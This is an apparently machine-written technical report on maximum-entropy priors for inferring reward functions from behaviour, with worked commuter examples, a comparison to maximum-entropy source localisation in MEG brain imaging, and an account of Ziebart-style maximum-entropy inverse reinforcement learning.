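# Maximum-entropy priors for inferring reward functions from behaviour

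## Why does behaviour fit many reward functions, and what is a least-informative prior?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent values from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The problem is difficult because quite different values can produce the same behaviour. For example, suppose a commuter can drive to work by motorway, which takes 20 minutes and has a £3 toll, or by a back road, which takes 30 minutes, is free and follows a river for three miles. Every morning the commuter takes the back road. The commuter may hate paying tolls, like the river or fear fast traffic. Indifference would explain the choice just as well, since someone who does not care which road they use still has to take one.

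### From values to choices

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state, to represent how much the agent values it. Suppose one commuter, the toll-hater, loses 0.1 units of reward for each minute of driving and 1 unit for each pound of toll. The motorway then comes to −2 − 3 = −5 and the back road to −3. Another commuter, the river-lover, also loses 0.1 units per minute but does not mind tolls and gains 1 unit for each mile of river. The motorway then comes to −2 and the back road to −3 + 3 = 0. Both commuters prefer the back road by 2 units, so someone who watches only their morning drives cannot tell them apart.

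Driving involves a series of turns, each of which affects the next. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another), a discount factor and a reward function. The discount factor reduces the value of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 road segments as the states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as the actions. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

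Given the discount factor β, the rewards r and the transition probabilities p, we can compute the policy π. Rawat and Rust (2026) write this as π = f(β, r, p) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics. A map like this, from an unknown quantity to the data it would produce, is called a forward model. IRL tries to invert it by inferring the rewards from observed behaviour.

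IRL is underdetermined, meaning that several reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, because a reward function can have more free entries than a policy. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a reward function that assigns a value to every action in every state has 30 entries. The policy has only 20 free entries, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. Even an observer who knows the policy, transitions and discount factor perfectly has ten too few numbers to determine the reward function.

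Knowing the rewards is more useful than copying the behaviour when circumstances change. If the government abolishes the toll, the toll-hater now compares −2 for the motorway with −3 for the back road and switches, while the river-lover stays on the back road. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, explain that the rewards that fit the observed behaviour form a feasible set, and that members of this set can lead to different policies in a new setting, so someone has to choose among them. Rawat and Rust describe work that estimated car buyers' preferences under Denmark's very high tax on new cars to predict the effects of lower rates. The tax had barely varied, so past behaviour gave little guidance. They also describe a route-preference model for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24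 per cent.

### The reward that explains everything

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they noted an awkward solution, a reward of zero in every state. Every policy then earns a total of zero, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward fits any behaviour.

The algebra shows how it gets in. Suppose the agent takes action a₁ in every state, and rewards depend on the state alone. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out Ng and Russell's theorem: this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

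(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is the list of rewards, γ is the discount factor, and P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for actions a₁ and a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent who keeps taking a₁. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state under a₁ minus that under a. The condition requires this difference to be at least zero in every state. When R = 0, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy in any environment.

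To choose among the rewards that pass the test, Ng and Russell's method takes one under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. It also penalises large rewards, which pushes the reward in most states towards zero. They offered these rules as heuristics. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that, when the observer knows the whole of an optimal policy, the method gives the same answer as starting from a particular belief about rewards that puts most of its weight near zero, then reporting the single most probable reward function. The rules therefore amount to an assumption about what agents value. That assumption may often be good, but it came from the analyst rather than from the observed behaviour.

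### What the prior does when the data cannot decide

Ramachandran and Amir made the assumption explicit. They start from a prior, P(R), which is a probability for each candidate reward function before any observation, and revise it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | O) = P(O | R) P(R) / P(O).

The likelihood, P(O | R), is the probability that an agent with reward R would produce the observed behaviour O. P(O) only rescales the results so that they add up to one. The agent is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it usually picks good actions but sometimes slips. The probability that it picks an action is proportional to exp(αQ*), where Q* is the best long-run value available after that action and α expresses confidence in the agent's competence.

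With α = 1, the commuter chooses an option that is better by 2 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. So the toll-hater and the river-lover each take the back road on 88 per cent of mornings, while the indifferent commuter, who has zero reward everywhere, takes it half the time. The probability of taking the back road ten mornings in a row is 0.28 for both the toll-hater and the river-lover, and 0.001 for the indifferent commuter. An observer who starts with a probability of one third on each of the three, then sees those ten mornings, ends with about 0.499 on the toll-hater, 0.499 on the river-lover and 0.002 on the indifferent commuter.

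Once the forward model allows for slips, the zero reward becomes very unlikely, because an indifferent commuter would choose at random and this one does not. The other two rewards give each morning's choice the same likelihood, so observing more mornings doesn't change the odds between them. An observer who starts at three to one that the commuter hates tolls will still be at three to one after ten thousand mornings.

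This matters once the toll is removed. The toll-hater would then take the back road with probability 0.27, and the river-lover with probability 0.88. The even-odds observer therefore predicts the back road with probability 0.57, and the three-to-one observer with probability 0.42. The two observers consider different roads more likely, even though they have seen the same data and accept the same model of choice.

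Statisticians call this partial identification. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes how, in the limit of infinite data, the data only locate a region of possible answers, and the prior determines what to believe within it. In ordinary problems, a large enough sample makes the prior's influence negligible, but *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) points out that under partial identification the shape of the posterior distribution depends on the prior however much data arrives.

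*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) points out, however, that learning the quantities data can identify may narrow the range of those it can't. Suppose the observer knows that each minute of driving reduces the commuter's reward by 0.1 units. Observing many mornings then reveals that the back road's reward is higher by 2, which implies that the dislike of a pound of toll and the liking for a mile of river add up to 1. If neither can be negative, each must lie between 0 and 1. Behaviour has narrowed the range, but how the total is divided between the two still depends on the prior.

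An observer who knows something about commuters should include it in the prior. One who knows nothing about them, or doesn't want to add a guess, needs a prior that adds as little as possible to the data, usually called a least-informative prior. The term describes a goal, and there are several competing definitions of it. This report covers the one based on entropy.

### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

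The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possibilities. It is largest when the distribution is most spread out. For two equally likely possibilities, (1/2, 1/2), it is log 2 = 0.693, using natural logarithms. For (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325. For certainty, (1, 0), it is zero.

Relative entropy compares p with a starting distribution u, the reference distribution:

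S(p, u) = −Σ p log(p/u).

Relative entropy is never above zero, and it gets closer to zero as p gets closer to u, reaching zero only when they are equal. Many authors drop the minus sign and minimise instead. If u is (1/2, 1/2), then p = (0.9, 0.1) scores −0.368. If u is (0.9, 0.1), the same p scores zero and the even split scores −0.511. An analyst who maximises relative entropy with no data gets u back. Plain entropy is the special case in which u gives every possibility equal weight.

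In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced the principle of maximum entropy, a rule of inference for choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that satisfy the known constraints. He came to it from statistical mechanics, after concluding that thermodynamic and information-theoretic entropy follow from the same logic, as *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts.

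Suppose a different commuter has three routes, of 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and we know only that the trips average 25 minutes. The commuter could take the first two routes half the time each, which gives an entropy of 0.693, or take the 20-minute route three-quarters of the time and the 40-minute route otherwise, which gives 0.562. Both distributions fit the average, but each rules out a route, and the average doesn't require this. The maximum-entropy distribution with the same average is about (0.616, 0.268, 0.116), with entropy 0.901. It gives every route a positive probability, which falls exponentially with the route's length, in proportion to exp(−0.083 × minutes). Without the constraint, each route would have a probability of one third.

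### Three different things to maximise the entropy of

Jaynes's principle needs a distribution to work on, and in the study of values there is more than one candidate.

Ziebart and colleagues use a distribution over behaviours, as the three-route example did. Among the distributions over whole routes that match real drivers' average features (miles of each type of road, number of left turns and so on), they choose the one with the greatest entropy. The calculation also produces a single set of reward weights. The distribution covers what the driver might do, and the method does not measure uncertainty about what the driver values.

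Ramachandran and Amir apply the same principle to a distribution over reward functions. They write that, when nothing else is known, it justifies a prior in which each state's reward is independent of the others and follows the same distribution, since any correlation would be an extra assumption. Their most agnostic prior is uniform, making every reward between some minimum and maximum equally probable. The spread of the prior reflects the observer's uncertainty about the agent.

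One of these entropies can be zero while the other is not. An observer who is certain that the first commuter is the toll-hater has zero entropy over reward functions, but still expects the commuter to slip onto the motorway occasionally, which gives an entropy of 0.37 over roads. An observer who thinks commuters never slip, but considers the toll-hater and the river-lover equally likely, has zero entropy over roads and 0.69 over reward functions.

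One can also treat a single reward vector as if it were a probability distribution. The idea comes from problems of the form y = Xp, which Grendar and Grendar discuss in *Why Maximum Entropy?*. Here y is a short list of measurements, X is a known table, and p is an unknown, longer list of probabilities. If p really consists of shares of a whole, its entropy makes sense. Rewards are not shares, but dividing each by the total forces them into that form. A reward of 3 in one state and 1 in each of three others becomes (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), with entropy 1.24 out of a possible 1.39. This entropy measures how evenly reward is spread across the states, not anyone's uncertainty. Adding 10 to every state's reward raises the entropy to 1.38, even though it changes no choice in a discounted task with no fixed end. Negative rewards, such as tolls, don't fit the scheme.

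The literature sometimes confuses a distribution over reward functions with a distribution over trajectories. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) write that maximum entropy yields an unbiased distribution over reward functions, then in the next sentence describe Ziebart's method as estimating a distribution over trajectories. Only the second description is accurate. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the same method as a way to choose the "most non-committal" reward, although the method keeps the distribution over paths non-committal, not the reward. Readers may therefore think that a successful model of routes also shows how to be neutral about values.

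Maximum entropy has been used on other problems with too many unknowns. In *Identifying Biomagnetic Sources in the Brain by the Maximum Entropy Approach*, Pai, Tseng and Lee use it to estimate the strengths of magnetic sources from far fewer detectors than sources, starting with almost no knowledge of which sources are active. Sensor readings depend linearly on their sources, but choices do not depend on rewards in this simple way, so it is unclear whether a maximum-entropy prior over reward functions gives similar help in inferring what an agent values.

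## How does maximum entropy recover sources from too few sensors?

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, from outside the head, the magnetic fields of small currents in the brain. Doctors use it to help find where epileptic activity starts. Locating the currents is hard because they could flow in many more places than there are detectors. For example, *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG* (Afnan, Fratello and colleagues, 2026) estimated currents at about 8,000 points using 248 detectors.

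The forward model, at least, is simple. Each reading is a weighted sum of the source strengths:

M = A·J.

J is the list of N source strengths, M is the list of d readings, and A is a table with a row for each detector and a column for each source. Each entry in A is the reading that one unit of current at the column's source would produce at the row's detector. The laws of electromagnetism and the positions of the sources and detectors determine these entries before anyone takes a reading. Because d is far smaller than N, the problem is underdetermined.

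### Deriving the solution

Pai and colleagues use a probability distribution P(r) over all possible lists of currents r and estimate each current as its average under P, so J = ⟨r⟩. They start with a reference distribution u(r) and choose the P with the greatest relative entropy S(P, u) among those whose average currents reproduce the readings, so that A⟨r⟩ = M. They ignore noise, so the match must be exact. Because currents vary continuously, the relative entropy is an integral rather than a sum.

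The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let κ be the multiplier for the requirement that probabilities add up to one, and let λ be a row of d multipliers, one for each reading. We then look for the P at which

S(P, u) − κ(∫ P(r) dr − 1) − λ(A⟨r⟩ − M)

stops changing when we vary P slightly. Varying P at a single r gives

−log(P(r)/u(r)) − 1 − κ − λAr = 0,

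and rearranging this gives

P(r) = u(r) exp(−λAr) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution is the reference distribution u multiplied by an exponential factor that depends on r only through Ar, the readings that r would produce. So if two lists of currents would produce the same readings, the odds between them are the same in P as in u, as with the toll-hater and the river-lover.

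It remains to find λ. Each reading supplies one equation,

−∂ log Z/∂λₗ = Mₗ,

where the left-hand side is the average reading of detector l under P. These equations are not linear, because λ sits inside an exponential, so we usually have to solve them by successive approximation. Fortunately, they also describe the lowest point of the function log Z + λM. The curvature of this function is the variance of the readings under P, which is never negative, so a computer can start from λ = 0 and go downhill without getting stuck in a false minimum. It is also a much smaller search than the original one, with one unknown for each detector instead of one for each source.

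### Three sites and one detector

Suppose three sites share one unit of current. A single detector has gains of 1, 2 and 3 for the three sites, so it would read 1 if all the current were at the first site, 2 if it were all at the second and 3 if it were all at the third. The detector actually reads 2.5.

The current could be split evenly between the second and third sites, or a quarter could be at the first site and three-quarters at the third. Any mixture of these two answers also fits. Adding 0.01 to both the first and third sites and taking 0.02 from the second changes the reading by 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.03 = 0 and leaves the total unchanged, so the detector cannot pick up the change.

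To use the formula, let r be one of three lists, with all the current at the first, second or third site, and let u give each a probability of one third. The probabilities in P are then proportional to exp(−λ), exp(−2λ) and exp(−3λ). The average reading must be 2.5. It is 2 at λ = 0, 2.575 at λ = −1 and 2.483 at λ = −0.8, and it reaches 2.5 at about λ = −0.834. This example can also be solved exactly. If x = exp(−λ), the constraint becomes x² − x − 3 = 0, so x = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.303.

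The three shares are in the ratio 1 : 2.303 : 5.303. Dividing each number by their total gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The commuter with three routes has the same probabilities in reverse order, because both problems have three evenly spaced values and an average a quarter of the way from one end.

The estimate fits the reading perfectly, but it may still be wrong. If the current were split evenly between the second and third sites, the estimate would place 12 per cent of it at a site that had none, and the mistake could not be detected from the reading.

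### How the reference distribution shapes the answer

Suppose now that u treats each current as an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance s². Write v for the list λA, which has one number for each site. At each site the formula multiplies exp(−r²/2s²) by exp(−vr), and completing the square shows that the result is another Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of −s²v. The relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one is

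−Σ ⟨r⟩²/2s²,

where the sum runs over the sites. Maximising this is the same as minimising the sum of the squared currents. The estimate is

J = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹M,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped and the rows of A are independent of one another. The variance s² has dropped out. This is the minimum-norm solution, one of the oldest methods in brain imaging, which people can derive and use without mentioning entropy.

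Gaussian currents need not add up to one, so for the three sites we have to add that total as a second constraint. The answer is then 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583. The table compares this with the earlier answer and with the answer when u still places the whole current at one site but favours the middle one. All three answers fit the reading of 2.5.

| Reference distribution | First site | Second site | Third site |
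|---|---|---|---|
| One third on each site | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on the three sites | 0.037 | 0.425 | 0.537 |
| Independent Gaussians with mean zero | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |

Mohammad-Djafari works out several other cases in *A Comparison of Two Approaches*. A Gamma reference leads to a penalty based on the logarithm of each current. A Poisson reference with mean m leads to the penalty x log(x/m) − x + m for a source of strength x. When the total is fixed, this is the relative entropy of the shares, with its sign reversed. So treating a list of intensities as if it were a probability distribution and maximising its entropy corresponds to a particular choice of reference distribution.

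The choice of prior affects the stated uncertainty as well as the estimate. *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (Huseynov, Orabe and colleagues, 2026) compared two Bayesian methods that use a linear forward model like the one above. One uses the Gaussian prior behind the minimum-norm solution, and the other uses a sparse prior, which switches most sources off. In simulations with known currents, the sparse method located the currents more accurately, and its uncertainty ranges contained the true values at closer to the intended rate. The minimum-norm method's ranges were too wide. Both methods still needed correction afterwards.

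### A test with 1,024 simulated sources

Pai and colleagues tested their method on a simulated brain with 1,024 sources, arranged in 16 flat patches of 64. Eight patches lay parallel to the scalp and eight at right angles to it. The detectors sat on a hemisphere 2 cm from the scalp. The researchers placed more of them near the part of the motor cortex where the activity would be, so they used some knowledge of the answer here even though they left it out of u.

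They divided the sources into 256 groups of four. In the reference distribution, each group is active with probability q. The currents in an active group follow Gaussian distributions, each with its own mean, and the currents in a silent group are all zero. The exponential factor changes both q and the means, and small changes in the means can have a large effect on q, so the four sources switch on or off more or less together. For example, a group might have q = 0.5, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 10 for all four sources. If fitting the readings raises the means to 11, the odds that the group is active increase by a factor of exp(4 × (11² − 10²)/20), or about 67, and q rises to 0.985. If it lowers the means to 9, q falls to 0.022. The estimated current of each source is q times its mean, so it is 10.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

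At first, Pai and colleagues gave the reference distribution no information about which groups were active. They set each q to a random number between zero and one, and each mean to a random value of up to 20 nanoamperes (nA) in either direction, the most they assumed the brain generates. The results were poor, as they had expected. They warn that fitting the readings does not guarantee a close match to the real currents unless the reference distribution contains enough knowledge of the activity.

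They then used the readings to build a better reference distribution, a procedure they call coarse graining. They changed the updating rule so that each new mean starts from the previous estimated current (q times the old mean) instead of the old mean. This makes the sources in a group more alike, which in effect reduces the number of unknowns. Once the misfit to the readings fell below about 0.7 per cent, they stopped and simplified the result. They gave every source with an estimated current above 2 nA in magnitude a new mean of 20 nA in the same direction, and set every other mean to zero. They repeated the procedure with a misfit limit of about 0.06 per cent, then ran the ordinary method from the result. A third round of coarse graining made little difference.

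In the first test, all 64 sources on one patch carried 10 nA and the rest carried no current. The error in the final estimate was 3.3 per cent of the size of the true currents. The method could also separate this patch from its neighbour when they were close together. The error stayed at around 6 per cent for gaps of more than 0.044 cm, but rose to about 70 per cent for gaps below 0.0044 cm. With the patches 0.0275 cm apart, the method failed for sources at depths of 2 cm or more.

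The second test used the same patch, but with stronger currents near its centre than at its edges. As the final procedure ran, the fit to the readings kept improving, but the error in the currents stayed at about 41 per cent. The main problem was false activity on the neighbouring patch. When Pai and colleagues allowed only sources in the true patch to be active, the error was still 22 per cent.

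A better fit did not help because the remaining errors, such as moving current between the three sites in the right proportions, hardly affected the readings. The first test also suited the procedure unusually well, because coarse graining gives every apparently active source the same mean strength, and the active sources in that test did all have the same strength. Both tests were easier than real brain imaging because the artificial readings contained no noise and came from the same table A that the method used to interpret them.

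### Why maximise entropy?

*Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) described the maximum-entropy distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Jaynes later supported the principle with a counting argument. Suppose we divide the unit of current in the three-site example into 100 equal packets and drop each packet at one of the sites. About 10²⁹ arrangements put 50 packets at the second site and 50 at the third. About 1.5 × 10³⁷ put 12 at the first, 26 at the second and 62 at the third, which is close to the maximum-entropy answer. Both splits give a reading of 2.5, but the second can happen in about 150 million times as many ways. This ratio grows with the number of packets.

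The argument works if every arrangement of the packets is equally probable. That is a substantial assumption for currents in a brain, and we made the same assumption when we gave each site a probability of one third. Counting arrangements gives the consequences of a uniform reference distribution without justifying the choice of one.

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson justified maximum entropy differently, by asking which rule for updating a distribution gives the same answer however we set out the problem. Their axioms require the rule to give a single answer, to give the same answer in different coordinates, and to give the same answer whether we analyse independent systems, or separate subsets of the possibilities, together or apart. They proved that maximising relative entropy meets these conditions, and that any other rule that meets them always gives the same answers. Jos Uffink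 objected in 1995 that the axioms require more than consistency, and that weaker versions allow a family of other entropies. The axioms also concern only how to update u, not how to choose it or how to describe the unknown.

The result closest to the brain-imaging problem comes from *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (Csiszar, 1991). Csiszar considered rules for choosing one list of numbers from all those that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Some basic postulates imply that the rule must minimise a kind of distance from a prior guess. Further postulates lead to least squares or relative entropy, depending partly on whether the numbers can be any reals, must be positive, or must be probabilities. So the axioms do not favour entropy in every linear problem, and they can also justify least squares for currents that can flow in either direction.

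Pai and colleagues require the average reading under P to equal M, whereas a Bayesian would require every possible list of currents to be consistent with M. In the three-site example, the three lists would produce readings of 1, 2 and 3, not 2.5, so if one of them had to be true, Bayes' rule would rule out all three. *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes a related objection, that seeing results with a certain average need not give us a distribution with that average. For example, someone who sees seven heads in ten tosses and applies Laplace's rule of succession will put the probability of heads on the next toss at 8/12, or about 0.67, rather than 0.7.

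The difference matters most for uncertainty. Take two sources with gains of 1, a total reading of 2, and independent Gaussian references with mean 0 and variance 1. Maximum entropy and Bayes' rule both estimate a current of 1 at each source. Under Bayes' rule with no noise, the two currents must add up to 2. The maximum-entropy distribution P leaves each variance at 1, so the sum has a variance of 2, even though the detector has measured that sum. Mohammad-Djafari warns that the method does not define a posterior distribution for the solution. The mean of P may be a good estimate, but we should not use its spread to measure how much we know.

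### Maximum entropy on the mean

Researchers now call this approach maximum entropy on the mean, because the constraint applies to the mean of a distribution and the mean is also the answer. Vaisbourd, Choksi and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Entropy on the Mean and the Cramér Rate Function*, define a cost for each candidate answer x,

κᵤ(x) = the smallest value of −S(Q, u) among distributions Q with mean x.

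The function κᵤ(x) is zero when x is the mean of u and positive everywhere else. Under mild conditions it equals the Cramér rate function from the theory of rare events, so the probability that the average of n independent samples from u lands near x shrinks roughly as exp(−nκᵤ(x)). This extends Jaynes's counting argument to any reference distribution, because the method selects the answer most likely to arise as the average of many draws from u.

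Real readings contain noise, so modern versions don't insist on an exact fit. They minimise

w·g(Ax − M) + κᵤ(x),

where g measures the misfit, often as half the sum of its squares, and w sets how much the misfit counts. There is still one multiplier to find for each reading.

The reference distribution u can also be learned from examples. King-Roskamp, Choksi and Hoheisel (2024), in *Data-Driven Priors in the Maximum Entropy on the Mean Method*, replaced u with a set of sample images, each with equal weight. The answer is then a weighted average of the samples, with larger weights on those that fit the data better. They used this to remove noise from pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, although they did not aim to compete with the best neural networks. They also proved that the expected error from using n samples in place of the true u shrinks at least as fast as n to the power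 −1/4 as n grows.

King-Roskamp, Rioux and colleagues (2026) improved this rate to n to the power −1/2 in *On the Computational and Statistical Efficiency of the Empirical Maximum Entropy*. Halving the guaranteed error now takes four times as many samples instead of sixteen. They also showed how to run the calculation on a few samples at a time, which makes much larger collections practical. The error in these theorems is the distance from the answer that the true u would give. That answer can still be far from the truth if the readings leave too much undetermined.

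King-Roskamp, Rioux and colleagues note that the method is not widely used in machine learning and image processing. It is more established in brain imaging, where *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements* (2026) lists it among the standard options, although it can take a lot of computing. Afnan and colleagues gave it a harder test than Pai and colleagues' simulations. They studied nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their brains while an MEG scanner recorded from outside. They used the MEG readings to estimate what each electrode should record, then compared the estimates with the actual recordings.

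For bursts of epileptic activity, the median distance between the estimated and recorded peaks was 15.6 mm. In one patient it was 3.5 mm. In another, whose activity peaked deep in the brain, the estimate was 28.3 mm away and too close to the surface. Errors were generally larger for deeper sources, even though the researchers had adjusted the method for depth. Some of the errors may have been inflated because the electrodes covered only part of each brain and did not clearly show some bursts that were visible in the MEG readings.

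These results show that the method can give useful answers with about 30 times as many unknowns as detectors, but not that entropy is the reason. Afnan and colleagues did not run a rival method on the same patients. They cite an earlier study of 24 children in which two other methods had errors of 15.4 mm and 20.7 mm, the latter from a method in the minimum-norm family.

### Conditions for the method to work

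All of these applications rely on a known, linear forward model. Afnan and colleagues calculated theirs from scans of each patient's head, using estimates of how well brain, skull and scalp conduct electricity. Linearity matters because it makes the average of the possible readings equal to the reading from the average currents. Suppose instead that a detector responded to the square of the current, and a source was equally likely to carry +1 or −1. The average reading would be 1, but the average current would be 0, which would produce a reading of 0. We could therefore match the readings on average and still get an estimate that did not fit them. Mohammad-Djafari had seen no extension of the method to nonlinear problems, and the map from rewards to choices is nonlinear.

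The method also benefits from physical limits on the unknowns. If the detector in the three-site example reads 2.9 instead of 2.5, maximum entropy with equal thirds gives shares of 0.008, 0.084 and 0.908. The minimum-norm solution gives −0.117, 0.333 and 0.783, but a share cannot be negative. Schachinger, Neuber and Carbotte describe the same problem in the study of superconductors in *Inversion techniques for optical conductivity data*. A standard method of inverting the data usually produced negative stretches in a quantity that cannot be negative, and further adjustments failed to remove them. Maximum entropy kept the answer positive. Bercher, Le Besnerais and Demoment build such limits in by defining u only on a convex set of permitted answers, meaning one that contains every average of its members, in *Building Convex Criteria for Solving Linear Inverse Problems*. The estimate is an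 average, so it must lie in the set too. The limits have to come from knowledge of the problem. Brain currents can be negative, so Pai and colleagues relied instead on a maximum strength of 20 nA.

Finally, the brain-imaging versions group neighbouring sources together. Afnan and colleagues used the readings to divide the surface of the brain into parcels, and Pai and colleagues got good results only after making the sources within each group more alike. It is reasonable to assume that neighbouring sources in the brain are alike, because neighbouring neurons often fire together. If active sources were scattered at random, making neighbours alike would produce estimates that show current in places that had none.

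## What does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximise the entropy of?

Maximum-entropy IRL maximises the entropy of a distribution over behaviour. In the 2008 version by Ziebart and colleagues, the distribution is over whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as a drive from home to work. In the 2010 causal version, it is over the actions available in each state. Both versions return a single reward function rather than a distribution over reward functions. The entropy therefore measures how unpredictable the agent's behaviour is, not how uncertain the observer is about the agent's reward function.

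### From feature counts to route probabilities

Ziebart and colleagues describe each route ζ by a list of counts, f_ζ, such as 12 miles of motorway and three left turns. They assume that the driver's reward for the route is a weighted sum of these counts, θ·f_ζ, with one weight in θ for each feature. The observer averages the counts over the routes that drivers actually took, which gives f̃, and requires the model to have the same averages:

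Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃.

A result that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 justifies matching averages. If reward is a weighted sum of features, an imitator with the same average feature counts as the driver earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Suppose an imitator uses the back road on 88 per cent of mornings, as the commuter does. Both earn −3.24 on average if the toll-hater's rewards are the true ones, and −0.24 if the river-lover's are, so the imitator doesn't need to know which commuter it is copying.

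Many distributions over routes have the right averages, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy. With multipliers θ for the feature averages and κ for the total probability, we look for the P at which

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f_ζ − f̃) − κ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

stops changing. Varying the probability of a single route gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ − κ = 0, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

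where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with the same reward are equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a route e times as probable.

The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the constraints. We read them as what someone values only because the formula looks like the choice rule of a person who pursues reward imperfectly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the resemblance to ordinary planning equations makes this reading "(somewhat) justified".

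To find the weights, we can maximise the probability of the observed routes. The average log probability of those routes is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ),

and its slope is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the observed counts minus the predicted ones. If drivers make more left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes up. The fit is best when the gap is zero, which is the original constraint, so maximising entropy and maximising likelihood lead to the same weights.

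The commuter with routes of 20, 30 and 40 minutes is a simple example, with minutes as the only feature and an observed average of 25. At θ = 0 the model predicts an average of 30, so the slope is −5 and the weight must fall. The predicted average is 26.8 at θ = −0.05, 24.2 at −0.1, and 25 at about −0.083. Maximum-entropy IRL would therefore assign this commuter a reward of about −0.083 per minute of driving.

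In a real road network, the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all. The algorithm instead works backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the ways to finish the trip from each state. The probability of taking an action in a state is the share of that state's sum that comes from routes beginning with that action. A second pass, forwards from the start, uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each road, which gives the predicted counts.

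### The sensor method with the roles exchanged

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes the distribution in a form that makes the comparison with brain imaging easy:

P(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here q(ζ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the route, and it occupies the same position as the reference distribution u in the sensor formula, u(r) exp(−λAr)/Z. When actions have deterministic results, q gives every possible route equal weight. The two methods share their algebra, but the quantity the analyst wants to know appears in a different place in each formula.

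| | Sensor method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | The current at each source | The reward weight of each feature |
| What the data constrain | The average readings | The average feature counts |
| What the entropy spreads out | A distribution over lists of currents | A distribution over routes |
| What the multipliers are | A by-product, λ | The answer, θ |
| What comes back | The average currents | One list of weights, and the route probabilities |

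In brain imaging, maximising entropy spreads probability over the unknown currents, and the multipliers have no further use once the currents have been estimated. In IRL, it spreads probability over routes, which the observer can watch, and the values are the multipliers. Unlike Ziebart and colleagues' method, an exact counterpart of the brain-imaging method would start from a reference distribution over reward functions and change it as little as the observed choices require.

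The sensor method also has far more unknowns than readings, whereas maximum-entropy IRL has exactly one weight for each constraint. It has so few weights because it assumes that a short list of features covers everything the driver cares about. A reward function with a separate value for each road segment in Pittsburgh would have over 300,000 entries, but Ziebart and colleagues chose only 22 features. Their choice of features determines far more about the drivers' inferred values than the entropy does.

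### Three roads from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with what they call an action-based model, the Boltzmann-rational one that Ramachandran and Amir use. The action-based model compares only the actions available at each junction. The two models differ when there are three equally good routes from A to B, and route 3 leaves A by its own road while routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and split later.

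The action-based driver sees two equally good roads at A and takes each half the time, and does the same at the fork. Route 3 therefore has a probability of 50 per cent, and routes 1 and 2 have 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one-third, so at A it gives the road shared by routes 1 and 2 a probability of two-thirds. On the return trip from B to A, the action-based probabilities change, although the three routes are still equally good.

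The action-based model can favour a worse route. Suppose route 3 is worse than the others by 0.5. The action-based driver takes it 38 per cent of the time and each of the others 31 per cent. Under the maximum-entropy model, the driver takes route 3 23 per cent of the time and each of the others 38 per cent. Ziebart and colleagues regard the action-based result as a defect, which researchers on sequence models call label bias.

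An uneven split is sometimes reasonable. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small roundabout the driver passes, most people would count them as one route, and giving them 25 per cent each and the other route 50 per cent looks more sensible than giving each a third. The maximum-entropy model counts routes as the map lists them, so drawing a road in more detail raises its predicted share of drivers. This is the same dependence on a reference distribution that affected the brain currents.

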